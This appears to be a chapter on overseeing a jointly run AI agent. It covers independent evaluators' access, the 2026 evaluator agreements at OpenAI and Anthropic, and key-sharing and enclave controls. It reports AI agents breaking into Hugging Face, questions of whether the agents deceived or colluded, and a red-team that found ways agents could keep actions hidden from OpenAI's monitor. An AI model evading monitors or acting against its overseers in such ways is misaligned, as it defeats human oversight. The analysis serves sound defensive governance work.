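A committee with its own budget can hire an outside evaluator to examine A's systems, which part-time members could hardly do themselves. Suppose the committee chooses an evaluator, E. A agrees to let E in and sends a draft contract under which A sets the questions, collects the records, picks the engineers E may interview and edits the report. Even if E's staff were completely honest, their report would cover only what A was willing to show them.

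Each term A wants gives it a way to hide something, but A also has a respectable reason for each one, which makes the draft hard to object to.

| What A wants to decide | What A can fairly protect | What A could hide |
|---|---|---|
| The scope | Staff time, and systems that have nothing to do with the agent | A second copy of the agent, outside the agreed scope |
| The records E sees | Customers' data, legal advice and passwords | The week in which the agent misbehaved |
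| Whom E interviews | Engineers with urgent work, or who don't want to take part | The engineer who objected |
| Who works on E's team | Secrets, from anyone who may soon work for a rival | A fault that only one specialist would recognise |
| Payment | Its budget, against an open-ended bill | Bad findings, if E fears losing the next contract |
| Redactions | Trade secrets and faults that attackers could exploit | The evidence against a conclusion that A likes |
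| Publication | Time to repair a fault before attackers read about it | An embarrassing report, until nobody cares |
| When the work ends | A way to remove an evaluator who leaks | Whatever E was about to find |

With black-box access to the model, E can only send it requests and read its answers. With white-box access, E can study the model's weights and internal calculations. Grey-box access is in between, and might include the model's private reasoning. In January 2026 a group of researchers defined three access levels that combine these types of access with the amount of information a company provides. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They thought AL3 would probably give the most accurate risk assessments, and suggested it for models far more capable than their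 predecessors and for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result.

All three levels concern what E can learn about a model. E could have the repair agent's weights and full documentation and still not know that A's engineers skip the vote on Friday nights. To find that out, E would have to read incident reports and internal messages and talk to the engineers. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access, might be able to do that.

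### Two investigations at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The data from the first visit had limitations, and the later visits let them review more data and run further experiments. To fill the gaps in their draft, they therefore needed the company they were investigating to invite them back.

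The three evaluators had six days, or at most 18 working days between them, to get through a great deal of material. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they acknowledged in their report have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also admitted that he lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together, so more time would have helped but might not have been enough.

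METR's standard for such an investigation is much more demanding. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards running. They should also find out whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and what in training caused the behaviour. METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data for this. It is difficult to see how anyone could do all of it in six days.

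E may also need AI to read A's log. If so, E should choose the AI, because A could influence the result by supplying one. E's staff should then read a random sample of the entries that the AI classified as harmless.

METR and Redwood had more time for another exercise. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and their OpenAI-issued computers never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

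So close supervision of the visitors didn't prevent useful work. They also had a narrower question than the Hugging Face team, and two people can expose a lot of weaknesses in one monitoring system in three weeks. But because of the terms on publication, the public learned much less from the exercise than OpenAI did.

### The promises of September and October

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, the evaluators would report incidents, assess whether models behave as intended, and check that companies follow their safety practices and commitments. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

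Six days later Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On the same day more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment or reward depend on what it finds.

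At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a commitment to outside auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, describes it as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could satisfy either description with an auditor who spends two weeks reading documents the company chose. The accord is also voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and what reaches the public.

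METR published more specific terms on 14 October. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* introduces the proposal, which has three parts.

- The part on alignment examines a developer's internal incidents, and asks whether training may be suppressing the evidence of something worse.
- The part on control asks whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
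- The part on AI research asks how much automation is speeding up the developer's own progress.

METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted evaluators to have the code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have.

### What the companies agreed to

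Anthropic signed up METR the next day, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers; Transluce, which examines the quality of tests; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The AI newsletter thezvi covers OpenAI's terms and Apollo's at length. The details of METR's terms at Anthropic come mostly from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

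| Evaluator | What it examines, and for how long | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards, with investment planned over five years | "Comparable to an employee's" in the announcement, but more limited at first | More limited than METR's, with details still open |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, from October | Six staff with office space, company hardware and roughly the system access of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
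| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope | Versions of the model from that run, with its training, test and monitoring records | OpenAI says reports will follow |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers unnoticed; six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
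| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests, safety documents and researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

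METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are only a month apart but differ in scope. METR can examine Anthropic's practices in general, but only one training run at OpenAI. METR had asked for the broader kind of assessment in its October proposal, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that its own version was "less expansive". The difference therefore came mainly from what each company was willing to allow.

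METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to the September pledges. It is slightly narrower than an employee's, since customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but the third is harder because the architecture can be both a trade secret and relevant to safety. For example, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down might be valuable to a competitor and would also weaken any monitor that reads the written reasoning. A source quoted by CNA made the broader point that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

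OpenAI's four agreements don't give evaluators employee-like access, though they may satisfy the looser White House accord. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It may do so, since Anthropic also asked for more control at first and became more open only late in its talks with METR.

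### Scope and records

thezvi observes that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the first task on Amodei's list. It is also the one for which a company has the most reason to prefer another topic, since the answer might be no. The announced assignments also leave out the speed at which AI is automating OpenAI's research, which METR had proposed to study. METR has meanwhile reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report.

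Splitting the work among several evaluators can conceal this kind of gap. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, and having several evaluators reduces that danger. But if A gave the log to one evaluator, the updates to another and the monitoring to a third, nobody would be responsible for noticing the second copy of the agent. All three reports could be favourable and correct even if everyone missed the copy. At least one evaluator needs permission to look at anything connected with the agent, including things nobody thought of when signing the contract.

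OpenAI takes the opposite approach. Its September principles, summarised in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, call for clearly defined requests agreed by both sides, and for access in proportion to those requests. This has some merit, because a clear question lets both sides see afterwards whether the evaluator answered it, and an evaluator with no limits could waste a lot of staff time. METR will also set its own priorities within its one training run. The principles listed investigations of critical misalignment incidents among the kinds of evaluation OpenAI would allow, but none of the November agreements is for such an investigation.

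A clear scope also does little good if the company selects the records. According to Mother Jones, Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Technical infeasibility deserves the most suspicion, because OpenAI built the systems and decides how easy it is to get information out of them.

A sensible contract would require A to give E a list of every copy of the agent, every incident report and every change of permissions. E would choose which items to examine. A could refuse an item, but E would record the refusal and the reason in its report. This still relies on A to write an honest list, so E should compare the list with the copies of the log that B and C keep. E can then ask A about any incident that appears in those copies but not on the list.

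### The team and the interviews

A company can reasonably want to know who enters its offices. Evaluators may later work for a rival, and thieves target them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had obtained no sensitive information. A also has to worry that someone from E will leave with a list of unrepaired faults.

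None of this requires A to choose E's staff. A could object to a named person on stated security grounds, such as a job offer from a competitor, and E would then choose the replacement. If A could reject people without giving a reason, it could turn down everyone who can read the permission service's code and accept only experts in other fields, such as statistics.

Letting A choose whom E interviews is even more dangerous. Suppose 40 people at A work on the agent, and four of them know that an engineer widened its permissions without a vote. If E interviews ten of the 40 at random, it has about a 70% chance of meeting at least one of the four. If A supplies a list of approved interviewees that leaves out those four, E will meet none of them, even if it interviews everyone on the list.

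Apollo's evaluators have a list of approved contacts at OpenAI. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches them, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to others. This helps evaluators who already know whom to ask for, but it does little for an employee with something awkward to report, who would first have to let the company know they want to report it.

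Apollo's terms also restrict what it can publish from conversations. It needs either independent proof or a formal attestation, meaning confirmation from OpenAI itself. The rule is fair in one respect, because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do harm. But some of the most important facts exist only in people's memories. If an engineer says that a manager told the team to ignore an alarm, and nobody wrote it down, OpenAI could keep the story out of the report by declining to confirm it. The terms let Apollo say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is a real concession, but readers would learn only that there was something OpenAI wouldn't confirm.

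Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Employees also need to know that they won't lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator. OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it dismissed in October had broken its rules on sensitive information, while one of them, Tomek Korbak, points to his contact with METR. Another, Mikita Balesni, links the week he left to a dispute over evaluators' access. In a statement quoted by thezvi, he says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements and asked colleagues why they had to, when Altman had already promised employee-like access. "Nobody had a good answer", he wrote. He doesn't say in that passage that OpenAI dismissed him for asking.

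Both sides could be telling the truth, because an engineer who emails a document to an evaluator may both help an investigation and break a confidentiality rule. All three researchers had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, so colleagues who deal with the November evaluators have reason to be careful, whatever OpenAI intended. A's contract with E should say that anything an employee tells E about the agent is an authorised disclosure. If A thinks a category of secret is too sensitive to share with E, it should name that category before the interviews begin.

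### Payment and other business

For now, companies often pay the outside evaluators who assess them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic explained this by citing the importance and urgency of the work, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

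The researchers' letter allows a company to pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Accenture has more trouble meeting the condition about other significant commercial business. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on its model Claude. Accenture therefore has a practice built around selling the product whose safety it is evaluating, and a damaging report could hurt its own sales. Accenture is presumably large enough to survive without Anthropic, and it may do careful work, but it is hard to see how the arrangement meets the letter's condition.

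METR is in a better financial position. It takes no payment for its risk assessments and no funding from AI companies or their executives, and in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also accepts free model access from AI companies. This may matter more than the social ties, because METR can replace a donor who leaves, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

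Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, to help them correct faults in training. This could make the models safer, but it looks more like a contractor's job than an auditor's, so it would be a mistake to count Goodfire as a fourth independent check. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The committee could collect a fixed fee from all three companies in advance and pay E when it delivers the report, whatever the report contains. E should also agree not to sell A anything else while it works there and for a year or two afterwards.

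### Redactions and publication

A redaction does less harm when readers know about it and have some idea of whether it matters. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. It worked from the full text, assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope, and tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on evidence that wasn't public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can then trust the public version almost as much as the private one.

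The test of OpenAI's monitoring had much weaker terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Some secrecy was reasonable, since the full report described ways to evade a monitor. But unless OpenAI disclosed the redactions, readers couldn't tell whether anything had been removed. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

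Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier for now. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and so far only METR has it. Readers can at least use the tiers to judge how much weight to give a favourable report. If a first-tier evaluator publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing or Anthropic refused permission.

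Apollo's agreement bars redaction requests made only because a finding is unfavourable, but companies rarely give that reason. If A wants to remove a paragraph about its engineer's secret override, it can say the paragraph would help attackers, and it may be right, so someone other than A has to decide. E and A could name a referee in advance, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, who would see the full text and rule within ten days. E would publish on a fixed date and mark where disputed text was left out, so that A couldn't gain anything by prolonging the dispute.

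B and C also shouldn't accept only the public version of E's report. In the monitoring test, only the operator received all 61 pages. The three companies share responsibility for the agent, so E should send the full report to the whole committee at the same time, before A can propose changes. A could still ask E to keep particular trade secrets in a sealed annex for the referee.

### Changes after the evaluator has finished

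A company may release a different version of a system from the one an evaluator tested. This happened to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity attempts to get help with hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". The final version may have been good, but the public had to take OpenAI's word for it, even though a capable government tester had been working on the same model.

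OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability in the monitoring system that affected the safeguards in use, but they said they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the system while they tested it, so their findings apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July.

OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations asks evaluators to describe the safeguard configuration they tested. A careful reader can then notice if the released version is different, but somebody still has to test the new one. The companies should reserve part of E's time and fee for a second visit, after A has made its repairs. E would record the hash of the version it tested, and A would need the committee's permission to release any version with a different hash before E had looked at it. If an urgent repair can't wait, the committee could approve it and E could test it the following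 week.

Most of OpenAI's engagements are short. Transluce has six weeks and Apollo has four months, whereas Amodei proposed ongoing access. Short pilots are a sensible way to start when nobody has settled the rules, but they leave the company to decide whom to invite back. This gives an evaluator who hopes to return a reason to be tactful. If A alone decides whether to renew E's contract, E has that reason even when writing its first report.

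The committee should therefore decide whether to renew E's engagement, with A's members in the minority. A could still exclude anyone from E who leaks or steals, and E would send a replacement. If A ended the engagement early, E could publish its findings so far and A's stated reason, and nobody could widen the agent's permissions until another evaluator had started work.

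## Dividing keys so that no party can act alone

The contract can freeze the agent's permissions until another evaluator starts work, but A's engineers can still edit the permissions file. B and C could make the freeze harder to break by requiring a secret key to widen the permissions and giving A only part of it. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a key like this. It is harder to make sure that A can't widen the permissions without the key.

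### Sharing a secret

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret into n shares so that any k of them are enough to recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it. Under a two-of-three rule, each share is a point on a straight line, and it takes two points to determine the line.

Suppose the secret is 7. Whoever sets up the shares picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so the numbers start again at 0 after 16. Each company receives one point on the line.

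- A's share is f(1) = 12.
- B's share is f(2) = 17, which becomes 0.
- C's share is f(3) = 22, which becomes 5.

A and C can now recover the secret without B. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the line goes from 12 to 5, a change of −7, which is 10 modulo 17, or 5 per step. Going back one step from A's point gives the secret, f(0) = 12 − 5 = 7.

A alone has only the 12. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 12; if it were 1, the slope would have to be 11; and so on. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so the 12 tells A nothing. (A real key is a number with nearly 80 digits, and the modulus is a prime number of about that size or larger.)

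A rule with a higher k needs a curve instead of a line:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. It takes k points to determine the curve. *How to Share a Secret* compares this with ordinary locks. If any six of eleven scientists should be able to open a cabinet, and no five of them, they need 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. With Shamir's method each scientist keeps one number.

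But whoever picks the line knows the secret. If A sets up the shares, A can keep a note of the 7 and ignore the rule. To avoid this, each company can pick a random line, send the others their points on it, and add up what it receives.

| | A's point (x = 1) | B's point (x = 2) | C's point (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's line, 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| B's line, 9 + x | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| C's line, 12 + 2x | 14 | 16 | 1 |
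| Total, modulo 17 | 12 | 0 | 5 |

The totals are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 7 + 5x. But no company has seen all three lines, so none of them knows the 7.

A thief could still steal A's share this year and C's the next. To prevent this, the companies can regularly change the shares by adding a random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 3x. The shares become 15, 6 and 14, and the secret is still 7. A thief with A's old 12 and C's new 14 would calculate 11. The companies also have to destroy the old shares, because a thief who found two of them could still calculate the secret.

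### Signing without assembling the key

The simplest way to use the shares is for two companies to send them to one computer, which rebuilds the key. If that computer belongs to A, then once B has helped approve a single repair, A can keep the key, 7, and approve everything else by itself.

A threshold signature avoids this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields use each other's methods, describes it as splitting a private key so that a set number of parties can sign together without any of them ever reconstructing the key. It works because the shares combine by simple arithmetic. For A and C, the recovery above is the same as

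secret = 10 × A's share + 8 × C's share (modulo 17)

since 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, which leaves 7. The 10 and the 8 are public and depend only on which companies take part. *NOMAI* (2026), which applies secret sharing to private model weights, notes that holders can add shares and multiply them by public constants without communicating.

In a toy scheme, the signature on a message is the key times the message, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. If the key is 7 and the message is 4, the signature should be 11, the remainder of 28. A computes 10 × 12 × 4, which leaves 4, and C computes 8 × 5 × 4, which leaves 7. They add the results to get 11, and neither has calculated the key. The scheme would be useless in practice because anyone could divide 11 by 4 in the same remainder arithmetic and find the key. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody has a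 practical way to reverse, and some require the parties to exchange several rounds of messages.

The companies might not need a threshold signature. Each could have its own ordinary signing key, and the machine that checks permissions could require two valid signatures out of three. This is simpler and shows who approved what, whereas a threshold signature usually looks the same whichever companies made it. But the checking machine has to store the rule and the list of keys, and somebody may be able to edit them. A threshold signature is most useful where the machine accepts only one signature, as many update systems do. If the companies choose it, they should also keep a record of who took part.

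### What a divided key can control

A key can protect only an action that needs one. In an AI system, there are at least four candidates.

| Power | What the divided key does | What A could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting the weights | Opens the encrypted file | Keep a plain copy once the file is open |
| Widening permissions | Signs the new permission | Replace the check, if it runs on A's machines |
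| Updating | Signs the new version | Install an unsigned version, if A controls what the servers accept |
| Releasing records | Opens encrypted log entries | Leave an event out before encrypting the log |

Stopping the agent isn't on the list because a divided key is a poor way to make something happen, even though it works well for prevention. B and C could jointly sign an order to stop, but A's servers would still have to carry it out.

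Suppose the agent finds a fault in C's payment code and needs permission to write to the code's folder. C's server accepts the agent's changes only if the permission has the joint signature.

1. A's engineer writes the request as a short file, with the exact folder, the hash of the agent's current version, a serial number and an end date.
2. A sends the file to B and C, who read it with their own software.
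3. B agrees. A and B each compute their part of the signature, and A's server adds the parts together.
4. C's server checks the signature and makes sure that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted. It then opens the folder to the agent.
5. All three companies store the file and its signature in their logs.

If A changes the folder after B has approved it, the signature no longer matches the file. If A resends last month's permission, the serial number is too low. Two approvals are enough, so C doesn't have to approve, but it could still block the change because it runs the server.

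The procedure is much weaker for a permission that concerns A's own machines, because A runs the check there and can remove it or replace the public key it uses. The check has to run on a machine outside A's trust domain, or at least on one that A cannot change alone.

B also has to know what it is signing. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people to sign each transfer. The thieves had altered the web page that the signers used, so it showed an ordinary transfer while the signers approved a different one. The thieves didn't have to steal any keys. If B and C review requests on a page that A's servers supply, A could deceive them in the same way.

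### How many holders to require

A higher k makes a key harder to misuse and harder to use. Suppose five independent holders each have a share, and each is reachable 95% of the time. A five-of-five rule works only when all of them are reachable, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. For a k-of-five rule, the probability is

the sum, for j from k to 5, of C(5, j) × 0.95ʲ × 0.05⁵⁻ʲ

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders from five. The same formula, with 0.05 and 0.95 exchanged, gives the chance that an attacker gets enough shares if each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised.

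| Holders required | Chance that enough are reachable | Chance that enough are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | almost 100% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.997% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 0.00003% |

Three-of-five is a good compromise here. It fails about once in 860 attempts, and an attacker has the same chance of obtaining three shares. Shamir makes a similar point about simultaneous loss and theft. If a fire destroys two of the five shares and a thief reads two of the remaining three, the owners can still recover the key and the thief can't.

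With only three companies, there is less room for compromise. On the same assumptions, a two-of-three scheme works 99.3% of the time and a three-of-three scheme 85.7%. The lower figure is probably acceptable for releasing the weights, which can usually wait a week, but it is far too low for an urgent repair.

These figures assume that holders are compromised independently, which is rarely true. Holders may use the same brand of key device, the same contractor for staff logins or the same web page for reading requests. Suppose each holder still has a 5% chance of compromise, but one percentage point comes from a fault that exposes all five at once. The chance that an attacker gets at least three shares rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Under a five-of-five rule, the chance that an attacker gets all five rises from about one in three million to one in a hundred. Requiring more signatures gives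 almost no protection against a shared fault, so once the threshold is reasonable, B and C would do better to use a different device from A's than to add a sixth holder.

Outages can have a common cause too. If the companies' key servers all run in one cloud region, an outage there will make them all unreachable at the same time, quite possibly when the agent needs stopping or repairing.

### The internet's root key

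One of the internet's most important keys is already managed this way. The domain name system turns names such as example.org into network addresses, and the root zone is the list at the top of that system. The root zone's key-signing key (KSK) lets computers check that the data they receive from the root zone is genuine. ICANN, a nonprofit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the KSK through its affiliate PTI, which does this work under the older name IANA.

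IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy* requires three of seven Crypto Officers to activate the device that holds the key. The officers must come from organisationally separate parties with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The operator keeps the device in its own building but can't properly use it without three outsiders. A, B and C could copy this by giving shares to people who work for none of them.

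Different parties also handle the preparation and the signing. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign prepares a file of the keys for the next calendar quarter a month or two ahead and sends it to IANA. The signing then takes place at a ceremony attended by ICANN and Verisign staff, outside auditors and the officers. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a fellow community representative writes that the representatives' presence is meant to build public trust. The devices that hold the key never connect to a network and can destroy it if they detect tampering. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page provides the scripts, audit logs and photographs of each ceremony for anyone to check.

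The complete signing key is inside the device, and the officers hold the credentials that activate it. This is easier to run than a threshold signature, in which the officers would combine shares of the key, but everyone has to trust the device's manufacturer. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) records that the operators updated their rules to accept devices certified under a newer standard, which gave them more vendors to choose from.

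Officers can also become unavailable together, as most did in spring 2020 when the pandemic kept them from travelling. ICANN held the April ceremony with a small staff, who used physical keys that several officers had sent in advance and signed nine months of keys instead of the usual three. The decision was reasonable and made openly, but for a while the operator's own staff could open enough officers' safe-deposit boxes to run the ceremony, which the arrangement exists to prevent. A, B and C should decide before an emergency who may hold a missing person's credentials, and rule out A.

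A quarterly ceremony would be much too slow for managing the agent's permissions, but it would suit rarer events, such as creating the joint key or replacing one of its holders.

### Keys that a cloud customer keeps

Customers of large cloud companies face a problem like B's, because their data sits on someone else's machines. Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud both let a customer keep an encryption key outside the cloud company's systems. The cloud company encrypts the data with one key, then has the customer's key server encrypt that key with the customer's own. To decrypt the data, the cloud company has to send a request to the customer's server, and the customer can refuse it.

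B could use this arrangement for the agent's weights. A would store the encrypted file but would need B's key server to unlock it each time A started the agent. B would see every request and could refuse any of them. If B's server broke, A couldn't start the agent, and if B permanently lost its key, the file would be unusable. The companies could reduce both risks by dividing B's role between B and C.

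Cloud companies also offer "customer-managed" keys that stay in the company's own key service. The customer sets the rules for using the keys, but the company runs the machines that apply those rules, so the keys give much less protection against the company itself than their name suggests.

Even an external key controls only the unlocking step. The cloud company normally keeps the unlocked data key in memory while it uses the data, so a refusal may not affect work that has already started.

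### After the weights are open

The same problem limits every scheme for dividing the key to the weights. The agent ordinarily can't run on encrypted weights, and once two companies agree to decrypt them, A's servers hold the unencrypted weights. A can then copy them to another machine and run a second agent there with no permission checks and no log. B and C can't stop this by withholding their shares or changing the key, because A no longer needs the key to use the weights.

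A signing key stays useful longer because the companies use it again for each new permission. But it constrains only machines that check signatures, and A's second copy of the agent won't check them.

One solution is never to assemble the complete weights. In principle, the companies could keep the weights as shares and run the agent directly on the shares. Adding shared numbers is easy, but multiplying two of them raises the degree of the curve, as *NOMAI* explains, so the holders need an extra step to bring it back down. A large model does an enormous number of multiplications. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* puts the overhead of computing on shares several orders of magnitude above that of protected hardware.

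A less demanding version gives each party a different part of the model. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant runs only some of the model's layers, and the weights keep changing in a way that leaves the model's output the same. Parts that a thief collects at different times therefore don't fit together. If B ran a third of the agent, A couldn't run it without B. But every answer would have to travel between the companies' networks, and a fault at B would stop the agent for everyone. The design also assumes that no participant or group of attackers has close to the computing power the whole system needs, which is more plausible in a large network of small participants than among three companies.

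### Attested confidential computing

The more practical solution is to decrypt the weights on A's premises without giving A access to them. In confidential computing, a processor runs software inside a protected area called an enclave and encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the machine's owner never has. Attestation lets an outside party find out what software is in the enclave.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the checks work. The manufacturer puts a unique secret into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a signature made with it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the hashes together with a new public key created for that session. B would use the signed hashes and key as follows.

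1. B sends the enclave a random number, and the chip includes it in the signed report. A therefore can't reuse an old report.
2. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
3. B compares the hashes with those of the software that the companies approved.
4. If everything matches, B encrypts its share with the enclave's new public key and sends it. Only the enclave can read it.

C does the same, and the key comes together only inside the enclave. A's engineers can switch the machine off, but they can't read the weights from its memory. If the approved software checks for a joint signature before accepting new permissions, the engineers also can't skip that check without changing the hashes.

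A hash shows only that the software is the version B expected, so somebody has to know what that version does. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that leaves remote login open, where an administrator could pass attestation and then log in and change the code. They recommend publishing the source code and building it so that anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file. B can then connect the hash to code that it or its auditor has read.

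The overhead of this protection is now low enough for ordinary use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* puts it below 7% for running models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how encryption now also covers the links between the multiple graphics processors (GPUs) that large models need. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would require AI chips that handle protected weights to prove their identity and configuration before they receive sensitive data.

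Enclaves have serious known weaknesses, especially when the machine's owner is the party under suspicion. Faults in the approved software and side channels, such as the timing of operations, can leak data. Physical access is a greater risk. In October 2025 the TEE.fail attack showed that someone who attached inexpensive equipment to a server's memory could extract secret keys, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. A could use such a signing key to produce a convincing report for an enclave that doesn't exist. A owns the building and the servers, so the companies should put the enclave in a data centre where A can't open the server's case unobserved.

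### A jointly run enclave for evaluation

An evaluator and an AI company have a milder version of this problem. The evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret, in case the company trains on them, and the company wants to keep its model's weights secret. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to satisfy both. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that the evaluators couldn't see the weights of the Gemini model under test and Google couldn't see the prompts.

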